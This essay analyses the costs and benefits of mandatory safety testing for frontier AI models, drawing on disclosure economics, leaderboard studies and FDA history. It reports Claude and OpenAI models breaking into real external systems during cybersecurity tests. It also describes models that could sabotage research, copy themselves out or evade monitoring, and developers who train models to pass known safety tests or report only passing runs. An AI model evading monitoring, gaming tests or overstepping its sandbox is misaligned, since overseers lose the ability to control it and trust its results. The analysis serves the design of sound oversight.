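Developers and outside testers already examine many frontier models voluntarily. Besides the government tests described above, the private evaluator Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it solved 39% of one set of hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI also runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. An estimate of a mandate's benefit should therefore count only the dangerous models that these tests would have missed, or that developers would have released despite a warning.

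Suppose that existing tests catch 40% of dangerous models and that the mandate raises the joint sensitivity, the share caught by at least one test, to 60%. If the false-positive rate stays at 10%, the gain in the worked example is:

Added value = p·(0.6 − 0.4)·(L − M) = 0.02 × 0.2 × $480 billion = $1.92 billion

This is about half of the $3.8 billion the test would be worth if nobody tested already. Additional false alarms would reduce the gain further. If the new test raised the share of acceptable models that are restricted from 10% to 15%, the gain would fall to $0.94 billion, and it would disappear at just under 20%.

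A second test adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both catch 40% of dangerous models but use the same tasks, the second adds nothing. If their results are independent, together they catch 64%, but they also flag 19% of acceptable models, up from 10% with one test. The second test is then worth $0.54 billion, less than a third of what the first is worth alone. A mandate that pays for different methods or fuller access will usually add more than one that has a second team repeat the developer's tests.

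A mandate can also add value without requiring any new test. If developers ignored a random half of the flags from their own tests, those tests would be worth $0.94 billion instead of $1.88 billion. A rule that made developers act on every flag would recover the lost $0.94 billion.

Voluntary tests are also easier to abandon than legal duties. If developers would cut back voluntary testing as competition increased, comparing the mandate with this year's level of testing would understate the mandate's value. An analyst therefore has to forecast how much testing developers would do without the rule, and that forecast may matter as much as the sensitivity of the new test.

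### Finding the danger after release

The worked example assumes that once the government releases a dangerous model, the catastrophe follows, but someone may notice the danger before then and the model may be withdrawn. The June episode showed that a developer can switch off a hosted model very quickly. If withdrawal would have prevented the catastrophe, the value of testing before release should not include preventing it.

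Let r be the chance that the catastrophe happens before anyone withdraws a dangerous model. If withdrawal costs as much as restricting the model from the start, catching the model before release saves r·(L − M) instead of L − M. The value of the test becomes:

V = p·s·r·(L − M) − (1 − p)·f·M = $5.76 billion × r − $1.96 billion

If r is 50%, the test is worth $0.92 billion. If r is below about 34%, the test has no value, because the false alarms cost more than the extra safety is worth. The government should then release even flagged models and watch them closely.

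This conclusion assumes that mistaken restrictions are permanent, but a later review could lift them. Suppose r is 10% and a review clears every acceptable model after a tenth of the cost of restriction has built up. False alarms then cost $0.2 billion instead of $1.96 billion, and the test is worth $0.38 billion. A quick appeal or retest could therefore matter even in a system that relies mainly on monitoring after release.

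If a model's weights can be downloaded, r is close to 100%, because nobody can recall the copies. The test is then worth the full $3.8 billion, about four times as much as for a hosted model whose r is 50%. The developer also can't keep monitoring the people who use those copies or repair the safeguards they have removed. The case for testing before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models, and also for hosted models whose weights are likely to be stolen.

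The value of r also depends on the type of danger. Even for hosted models, it may be low for fraud and high for biological weapons. A developer that notices fraud can cut off the accounts involved before most of the damage occurs, but switching off a model that has explained how to make a biological weapon doesn't remove the explanation from the user's notes.

Restricting a hosted frontier model may delay some of the harm without preventing it, because a downloadable model with the same ability may appear within a year. In tests AISI ran in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and AISI has since found smaller gaps. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems.

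Testing after release has the advantage of keeping up with changes. In the interview study, the agent's reliability shifted even between logged updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a review, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks, and applies to one product. But a mandate that ends on launch day would leave officials relying on a result that may soon be out of date.

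### Why developers value information less than society does

A test is usually worth less to a developer than to everyone else, because the developer decides based on its own gains and losses. This gap increases the need for a mandate. The interview study's model of a firm similarly includes only the firm's losses from each failure, although a candidate may also miss out on a job when an interview goes wrong.

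For a frontier developer the difference could be enormous. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $500 billion, but the developer only $50 billion, because courts can't collect more than the company has. Suppose also that restricting the model would cost society $20 billion, of which the developer would lose $5 billion and its users the rest. At the same 2% prior, the test's value to the developer is:

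V = 0.02 × 0.6 × $45 billion − 0.98 × 0.1 × $5 billion = $0.05 billion

The test is worth $50 million to the developer and $3.8 billion to society. A developer acting only in its own interest would refuse to pay $100 million for it, although the test is worth 38 times that amount to society.

The developer would also need stronger evidence before acting. It should restrict the model only if the chance of danger is above 10%, compared with 4% for society. A flag raises the chance to 10.9%. If restriction would send $1 billion in profits to rivals, the developer's threshold rises to 12%. It should then release the model even after a flag, so the test is worth nothing to it. Society loses much less than $1 billion, because the rivals gain the profits and customers still get a service.

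A developer gains little when its test results help others. Hospitals and banks can strengthen their defences after reading about a model's new hacking ability, and rival companies can check their own models for it, but they don't normally pay for the test.

Testing can also be worth more to a developer than to society. A minor but embarrassing failure may drive customers to rivals and hurt the company more than it hurts society, so the company may test for such failures more than society needs. Developers may also care about harm to others for its own sake. Anthropic says it set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests, knowing this would annoy users. Testing is most likely to be worth less to the developer than to society when it concerns rare catastrophes whose damage no company could pay for.

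If the developer in this example keeps control of the release, a law that only requires the test won't close the gap. The developer would pay for the test, see the flag and launch anyway. The law would obtain the $3.8 billion only if it gave the decision to someone who counts the whole loss, or made the developer bear more of it.

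## How developers change their behaviour under a testing requirement

The proof that free information never has negative value assumes that a government can ignore a test result and be no worse off than if there had been no test. This is true if the test only produces a result. But under a mandate, developers know long in advance that a test is coming, and they can change the model, the test conditions or their other safety work in response. The government can't undo those changes by ignoring the result.

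In the worked example, the proof uses the same 2% prior with the test as without it. Suppose instead that developers move staff from general safety work to test preparation, and new models become more likely to be dangerous. If the government restricts every flagged model, its expected loss per model is:

Expected loss = $2 billion + $210 billion × p

At a prior of 2% this is $6.2 billion, compared with $10 billion without a mandate. At 3.8% it reaches $10 billion, so the mandate has no net benefit. Above that, the mandate does harm, even though the government understands the test perfectly and makes the best use of its results.

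### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Economists first studied reactions to this kind of requirement in laws that make companies disclose what they know about their products. If companies know their product's quality and can prove it at no cost, such a law may be unnecessary because of a process economists call unravelling. Buyers who know nothing about a product's quality expect it to be average, so every company above the average gains by disclosing. This lowers the average among the silent companies, so the best of those disclose too, and so on until only the worst company is silent.

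Unravelling stops early if some companies really have no result to disclose. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, assumes that some tests are inconclusive and that buyers can't tell a company without a result from one that is hiding a bad result. By Golding's equations, companies hide the worst 9% of their results if one test in 100 is inconclusive, and the worst third if one in four is.

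A disclosure law is meant to stop developers from hiding bad test results, but it can also discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will avoid testing only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is optional, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding bad news, so the seller has nothing to lose by testing. When the law makes sellers reveal every result, buyers take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested, and they treat the product as average. Testing is free in their model, so the seller isn't avoiding it to save money.

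Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, add a cost of testing that differs between companies. They assume that companies and buyers start with the same beliefs about how harmful a product is, that buyers can't see whether a company has tested it, and that a company that tests learns the exact harm and can prove it. When disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Mandatory disclosure requires them to publish both, which makes testing less valuable to them, so fewer companies test. Either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure reveals more of what companies know but reduces how much they learn. Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings.

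*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is optional, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. Its model assumes that the seller and the buyer start out equally ignorant and that the seller has all the bargaining power. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops the assumption of equal ignorance. In its example, a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the foundations may avoid hiring a surveyor, so that buyers assume an average risk. An owner with no such suspicion may pay for a needless survey to distinguish their house from riskier ones. A frontier developer is often like the first owner, because it has watched its model throughout training and may suspect a problem before anyone tests for it.

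In all these models, the seller chooses whether to test. A duty to test removes that choice. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could perfectly regulate what companies find out, a duty to disclose would no longer reduce testing. But real duties to test are much narrower. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Similarly, an AI mandate that listed only biological and cyber tests would leave developers free not to test for deception. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would publish the results of their own risk assessments, which gives them a reason to avoid assessments that might produce bad results.

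Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that stricter enforcement of disclosure reduces selective reporting but also makes companies look for less information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting.

In these economic models, a bad product harms the people who buy it, so they apply only partly to frontier AI. A business has little reason to pay less for an AI model because a stranger might use it to build a weapon. Good results on tests for such dangers therefore win few sales, and developers have less reason to run those tests voluntarily than the economic models imply. That leaves less voluntary testing for a disclosure law to discourage, which strengthens the case for combining such a law with a duty to test.

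### When developers decide how long to keep testing

A company that must test before release can give up on a product before the evidence is good enough. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a company that pays for experiments on a product that is either good or bad for society. The results are public and the company can't fake them. They raise or lower the probability that the product is good, until the company abandons or releases it. More evidence arrives after release, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. Without regulation, the company would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

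The government can make the company pay for harm or order it to withdraw the product when the evidence becomes bad enough. It can also require approval before release. The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company receives all of it, full liability is enough, because the company has the same gains and losses as society. If others receive some of it, full liability makes the company abandon products too early, release them too late and withdraw them too soon.

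Under an approval requirement, the regulator controls release, but the company still decides when to stop experimenting. If the product's benefits to others are small, the company spends too long on doubtful products, because it would profit from approval even if the product were bad. Liability corrects this. The company gives up too early when the benefits to others are large, and in that case Henry and colleagues recommend dropping liability and lowering the standards for approval and for staying on the market. Requiring a minimum number of tests wouldn't stop the company from abandoning the product afterwards. The government could address the problem more directly by paying for some of the testing.

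Frontier developers might welcome the advice to drop liability, since their AI models plausibly bring large benefits to others. But in the main version of Henry and colleagues' model, a bad product does harm steadily while on the market, so withdrawing it limits the damage. An AI catastrophe could happen all at once. The researchers report that many of their results still hold when harm is sudden, but liability then no longer leads the company to withdraw the product, so the government must be able to order a withdrawal.

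Approval matters more when withdrawal is difficult. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are hard to undo and work out when a regulator should commit not to review its approval later. Even without that commitment, a later review could do little about a model with downloadable weights.

### Training towards the test and reporting the best result

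AI developers can sometimes manipulate test results, although Henry and colleagues assume that companies can't. Some of the best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers. The leaderboard measures what users like, which has little to do with danger, but it shows how developers behave when a score matters to them.

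Singh and colleagues measured the effect of training towards the test by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer could use the same method to lower its model's score on a safety test, by training the model to refuse the known test questions while leaving the dangerous ability in place. In the worked example, the test would be worthless if this training reduced the test's sensitivity to 20.4% or less.

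Singh and colleagues also found that the leaderboard let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differed only by luck, the highest would on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but this conflict of interest doesn't change the statistical advantage of choosing the best of many scores.

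The equivalent in safety testing is to keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, which are either all dangerous or all acceptable, and reports only a passing result. If the results are independent and the test is as accurate as in the worked example, at least one of ten dangerous versions would pass 99.4% of the time. Even if the government knew about the practice, the test would be worth only $58 million per model. If the government saw all ten results and restricted the model when at least four versions failed, the same tests would be worth $8.8 billion. Results for similar versions wouldn't be fully independent, so the real difference would be smaller, but hiding the failures would still destroy much of the information the tests could provide.

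Developers can also get more favourable results by putting little effort into elicitation. They can stop looking once the model has passed, without falsifying anything. In the earlier example, weak elicitation halved the test's value. *Test Design* describes a related problem: when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and a government could do better by raising the standard for passing.

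Outside testers may not solve the problem if the developer chooses and pays them. Dranove and Jin mention smog inspectors who may pass failing cars because a reputation for easy passes brings in business. They also describe a theoretical result that companies can bias published ratings by shopping around and publishing selectively, even if every rating agency is unbiased.

### Cutting other safety work

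Developers have limited staff and computing power, so working to pass a required test may leave less of both for dangers that the test doesn't cover. Dranove and Jin review theory showing that companies required to disclose one aspect of quality may invest in it and cut back on others. Hospital report cards may have led hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improves their scores without improving care.

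Government testing may also displace testing by competitors, who have a reason to expose unsafe products if doing so gets those products blocked from sale. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, show that testing by a regulator crowds out testing by competitors and can reduce companies' efforts to comply with the standard.

These arguments come from theory and other industries, and they don't show how much safety work AI developers would drop. In the worked example, the prior would have to nearly double, from 2% to 3.8%, before the increase in danger cancelled the test's benefit. That would take a large change in behaviour, though a smaller change would be enough if the test was weak.

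### Keeping models inside the company

If a mandate applies only at release, a developer can avoid it by keeping a model for internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) describes how such a model could still cause harm. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developer didn't intend, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Some of this could happen during training. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but it recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

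If a quarter of the expected harm from a dangerous model comes from internal use or theft before the release test, restricting the release can prevent only $375 billion of the $500 billion. The value of the test then falls from $3.8 billion to $2.3 billion. The test has no value for a model that the developer never plans to release and so never submits.

Developers can realistically keep a model internal instead of releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources see a dangerous and widening gap between AI's power and human control. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the same reporting, says staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products, or stop training more powerful ones.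 The debate is about safety, and the US has no testing mandate yet, so it isn't evidence that developers are avoiding one. But a mandate that made release slower and less certain would make internal use relatively more attractive.

Developers could also release models first in countries without a mandate. For hosted models, Congress could remove much of the advantage of doing so by covering every model offered to American customers. This would work less well for open-weight models, because Americans could download copies from abroad. Any estimate of how often developers would move a release will be a guess until a mandate is in force.

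### Making models safer because a test is coming

A testing mandate can also lead developers to improve their products. In Golding's model, companies invest too little in quality when buyers have imperfect information about it, because a better product doesn't earn enough extra. Mandatory testing gives them a reason to invest more. The law is worthwhile if the gain in quality is greater than the cost of testing, though Golding warns that results like these depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

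This effect, called deterrence, makes models safer before anyone sees a test result, so it is a benefit of the mandate but not part of the value of information. The table shows deterrence and the value of information separately, using the accuracy and costs from the worked example. In every row, the prior would be 2% without the mandate.

| Prior under the mandate | Benefit from the change in developers' behaviour | Value of information | Total benefit |
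|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $7.5 billion | $0 | $7.5 billion |
| 1% | $5.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 2% | $0 | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 3% | −$5.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 4% | −$10.0 billion | $9.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |

An analyst who counted only the value of information would rank these outcomes in reverse order, because the government learns more from a test when developers make more dangerous models. The total still leaves out what developers spend on making models safer, which is a cost of the rule.

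A mandate can be worthwhile even if no model ever fails. Suppose the test is perfect, and developers fix every dangerous model before they submit it. Every model passes, so the results never change a decision, but the mandate prevents $10 billion in expected harm per model. Someone who looked only at the results might conclude that the test was useless and repeal the mandate.

Deterrence works only if developers expect a bad result to have consequences. At a prior of 0.5%, a flagged model is still so unlikely to be dangerous that a government deciding case by case should release it. Developers who foresaw this would have no reason to make their models safer. A law that made the government restrict every flagged model would lose $550 million per model at that prior, as calculated earlier, but if it kept the prior at 0.5%, it would preserve deterrence worth $7.5 billion. Such a law can be worth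 having because it affects how developers build their models, even if it looks wasteful once the models are finished.

The threat of restriction may be a weak motive for expensive safety work on rare dangers. Suppose a developer does this work before anyone knows whether its model is dangerous, and restriction would cost it $5 billion, as in the earlier example. If the model would have been dangerous, the work reduces the chance of restriction from 60% to 10%, saving the developer an expected $2.5 billion. But there is only a 2% chance that the model would have been dangerous, so in advance the expected saving is just $50 million. The motive is weaker still if the developer can pass more cheaply by training the model towards the test.

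A test can reduce developers' incentive to make models safe, because it blocks some dangerous models before they cause harm the developer would have to pay for. Suppose a developer would have to pay $50 billion after a catastrophe. Without a test, turning a dangerous model into an acceptable one saves it $50 billion. With the test, the government would have stopped the dangerous model 60% of the time anyway, so the saving is only $22.5 billion. If the developer would pay only $2 billion, perhaps because nobody could trace the harm to its model, the test raises the saving from $2 billion to $3.3 billion. The saving is the same with or without the test when the developer would pay about $4.2 billion, so testing adds most to deterrence where liability is weak.

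There is little direct evidence of deterrence in frontier AI. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards after seeing worrying results, so that case is better evidence of the value of information than of deterrence. Researchers could measure deterrence by comparing safety work on models just above and just below the mandate's threshold, though developers might deliberately keep some models below it.

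### Design choices and their costs

Legislators can make the harmful reactions harder without giving up deterrence, but most remedies take time or make some results less reliable.

| Design choice | Reaction it limits | Cost in accuracy or time |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed test questions | Training towards known tests | Outsiders can't check the questions for errors, and testers must keep writing new ones |
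| A register of every version tested, with all results | Reporting only the best result | Reviewing the results takes time, and developers may run fewer optional tests |
| Independent testers assigned by the regulator | Weak elicitation and shopping for lenient testers | Testers need time to learn about the model, or they will miss more |
| Open-ended testing as well as listed tests | Neglect of dangers that aren't on the list | Testing takes longer, and results are harder to compare between models |
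| Tests before internal use | Keeping dangerous models inside the company | Results may not apply to the final version, so testers must repeat some tests |

A regulator can announce which dangers it will test for and which results lead to restriction, so that developers know what to fix, while keeping the test questions private. Keeping them private is hard when the developer hosts the model, because the developer may be able to read the questions as they arrive.

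Keeping test questions private may also affect some tests differently from others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Hiding the test items and their weighting narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions, and customer satisfaction is a poor proxy for safety. Still, a regulator should check a private test against other evidence rather than assume that secrecy has made it accurate.

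To stop developers from hiding failures, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Publishing every score suits a safety mandate better than limiting tests. A limit could discourage developers from testing early and often, which is how they find problems while they are still easy to fix. A regulator could instead allow unlimited tests and require developers to report all of them, at least confidentially. Required reporting would restore some of the incentive to avoid learning bad news, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum amount of testing.

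*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to keep testers independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for favourable ones, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they might benefit from such rules.

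Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the first at best, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. They say the third and fourth aren't feasible yet. A mandate passed now would therefore still depend partly on developers' honesty, even with independent testers.

Tests before internal use would close the largest gap in a release-based mandate, but a model can change a lot between its first internal use and its release. Developers could run a short set of tests before the first internal use, repeat them after major training, and do a fuller assessment before release. The early tests would take less time if they covered only abilities that are dangerous inside the company, such as breaking into its systems or evading its monitoring. Tests of whether the model can help with fraud could wait until the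 public was about to get access.

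## What testing and delay cost

A testing mandate has four drawbacks. Someone has to pay for staff, computing power and secure facilities. Users wait longer for new models. Developers have to restrict some acceptable models because the test flags them by mistake. Testing can also cause harm, for instance if a model breaks out of the test environment.

In the worked example, the test is worth $3.8 billion after subtracting the cost of false positives, which is $1.96 billion per model. Subtracting that cost again would count it twice, but the other three costs still need to be subtracted.

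### Running the tests

The computing for many tests is cheap. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs, covering nine models and nine sets of tasks, for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on the AI Security Institute's hardest network cost $168, so a dozen attempts at that price would cost about $2,000. Larger security tests use far more computing power, and Axios reports that some are becoming too expensive for testers to build.

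Writing hard tasks can cost more than running them. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular security benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Forty flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, and testers would have to replace each flaw after the software's maker fixed it.

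The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its release. At an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1 million and 20,000 hours would cost $4 million. Secure facilities for classified work may cost more than any single test, but they can be used to test many models.

If facilities and the developer's staff time brought the total to $20 million per model, that would be more than twice the sum of the highest of these figures, but only about 0.5% of the test's value in the worked example. A small evaluator still couldn't afford that, so a mandate has to specify who pays.

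### Harm done by the tests

Axios reports that OpenAI's models acted autonomously when they broke into Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic blamed both the set-up and the models, which it judged had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

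No US law required these tests, so the incidents are part of the baseline without a mandate. A mandate could prevent some similar incidents by setting standards for isolating test environments. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter isolation and monitoring help but don't solve the problem, because it is hard for people to contain something much smarter than they are.

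Giving more testers access to a model also creates more ways to steal it. If the theft of a dangerous model would lead to the catastrophe in the worked example, each percentage point that testing adds to the chance of theft adds $100 million to the expected cost. It would therefore be worth spending $20 million on security to avoid half a percentage point of that risk.

Security benchmarks can also do harm that is harder to notice. If a tester buys an unpublished flaw and keeps it secret, everyone who uses that software stays exposed for as long as the benchmark is in use. When Canal raised the problem of buying flaws, one frontier company replied that its model could look for new ones on the open internet. That would save the tester money, but the test would then target other people's systems.

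### How to price a day of delay

While testers examine a new model, people can go on using the old one. The loss from delay is therefore the new model's advantage over the model already available, for the number of days by which testing postpones its release:

Delay cost = days lost × A × s × g

Here A is the daily value of all AI use minus the cost of providing it, s is the share of that use that would move to the new model, and g is the proportion by which the new model would make that share more valuable.

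A useful starting point for A is a survey that the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson described in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Across about 82 million adult users, that comes to a consumer surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay) of $97 billion for 2024, or $266 million a day. This estimate excludes the value to businesses and developers' profits, and many more people use AI now.

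Revenue is a less direct guide to the cost of delay. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $55 million a day. Most of that continues when a launch is delayed, because customers keep paying for the old model. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, and half of the increase came from rivals' customers, each day of delay would cost about $2.7 million in revenue that wasn't taken from rivals, and less in profit.

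The table combines these figures with guesses about s and g.

| Case | Value of all AI use per day (A) | Share that moves to the new model (s) | Improvement (g) | Cost per day | Cost of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.27 billion | 20% | 10% | $5 million | $0.16 billion |
| Middle | $1 billion | 25% | 20% | $50 million | $1.5 billion |
| High | $2 billion | 40% | 25% | $200 million | $6 billion |

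The low case uses the 2024 consumer figure alone. The middle case assumes that the total has grown to $365 billion a year, including businesses and developers' profits, and the high case assumes twice that. The highest daily cost is almost 40 times the lowest, so the $50 million figure is only illustrative.

Developers could narrow the range with their data on how quickly users move to a new model and how much more they pay for it. Researchers could also repeat the survey but ask how much people would have to be paid to go back to the previous model for a month, which would measure the new model's advantage directly.

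The daily cost of delay can also be used to check the worked example's $20 billion cost of restricting a model. At $50 million a day, $20 billion equals the cost of keeping the model from everyone for 400 days. If a retest cleared a wrongly flagged model after 60 days, the mistake would cost $3 billion.

### What shortens or lengthens the delay

A 30-day test can delay a release by less than 30 days. If the developer needs 20 days for other work before launch, such as preparing servers and writing documentation, and testing starts at the same time, the test delays the release by only ten days, at a cost of $500 million. If trusted partners who use the model during those ten days receive 40% of its benefits, the cost falls to $300 million, a fifth of the original $1.5 billion. However, starting early means testers may examine a version that differs from the final one.

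Queues have the opposite effect. Suppose a single government team tests one model at a time, taking 30 days for each, and developers submit a new model every 40 days on average, at irregular intervals. The team would be idle a quarter of the time, yet a model would wait an average of 45 days for its test to begin. That wait would cost $2.25 billion, more than the delay from the test itself. A second team would cut the average wait to about three days and save about $2.1 billion per model, far more than the team could plausibly cost.

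Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992 to shorten a similar queue, and the agency has accepted review deadlines in return. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and they attribute about two thirds of the fall to the fee laws.

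With shorter product cycles, a developer might split one big release into two smaller ones. If each brings half the improvement, each delay causes half the loss and the total stays the same. But testers then have twice as many models to examine, which lengthens the queue, and a model may be nearly out of date when it passes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten or eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and a 30-day test would take up about two fifths of that time. Developers might respond by saving up improvements for fewer releases, which would make users wait for the next release as well as for the test.

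Foreign and open-weight rivals change who loses from a delay. If a rival releases a similar model during the test, users lose less because they can switch to it. The developer loses sales, though, and its country loses the profits if the rival is foreign. The test may also prevent less harm, because attackers can switch too.

Delay would do more harm under the SAFE draft, which requires tests before a company uses a model internally. Developers rely on their newest models for their own research, so delaying one model would also delay later ones.

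### When a temporary hold helps

Some of the waiting time can be useful in itself if it lets people prepare for what a model can do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens for AI models that can find flaws in software. It analyses a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the released fix, and write code to exploit it. An AI developer decides when each side gets the developer's new model.

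If attackers and defenders get a new model at the same time, attackers gain at least as much as defenders, because defenders have more steps to complete and users don't install fixes any faster. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent and defenders end up hardly better off. Withholding the model from everyone gives neither side an advantage, so a delay helps only when defenders have the new model and attackers are still using the old one.

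For the release of Mythos Preview, the best head start in the main calculation is 24 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of what the models could do, some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the release. One example of the benefit is Mozilla, which used early access to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release of Mythos Preview.

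The number of weeks is much less reliable than the general result. A panel of five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the models' abilities from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the cost of delay, so they assumed that each week of delay costs 5% of the damage an attacker does in a week by exploiting one completely unprotected flaw. If delay costs $50 million a day, that flaw would have to cause $7 billion of damage a week, so the two flaws in the calculation would have to stand for a great many real ones. The best head start is shorter if delay costs more relative to that damage, and theft or a rival's release could end the head start early.

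If only government testers have the model for 30 days, defenders get nothing from it during that time except any warnings the testers pass on. If defenders such as hospitals, banks and software makers can also use the model during those 30 days, the benefit to them offsets part of the loss from the delay. The partner phase in the June executive order could give them this access, but it comes after the government's period of access. Running both phases at once would save time, but testers would have less chance to stop a model before any outsider used it.

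Anthropic has accepted a delay at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and other developers can keep training their models.

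This delay affects training rather than the release of a finished model, so the estimate can't be used to calculate the cost of a 30-day test. It does show that the time one company loses is a poor measure of how much safety everyone gains.

### Sixty years of argument about drug approval

The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. In response, Congress tightened American drug law in 1962. Companies already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and now they also had to show that it worked. The law also removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's review and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

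Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, examined what patients had lost because of the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new compounds a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law.

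Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached them, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. They saved at most about $150 million by not buying ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases. The law added $7 million to $15 million to the FDA's yearly budget, so the benefits lost from missing drugs were at least 20 times the added public spending.

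Peltzman also argued that the share of new drugs that didn't work had hardly changed, so an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect. A test that blocks good and bad products at the same rate provides no information. But in the American Medical Association evaluations that Peltzman used as a check, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman considered this drop suggestive, but found that the money patients wasted on such drugs was small compared with the benefits of the others.

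Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes how the FDA and its supporters replied at Senate hearings in 1973. The agency said the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model had already accounted for that. It also said the number of truly important new drugs had been roughly stable for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that the agency's list of important drugs rested on subjective judgements. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales show what doctors prescribe, not necessarily what works, and challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked.

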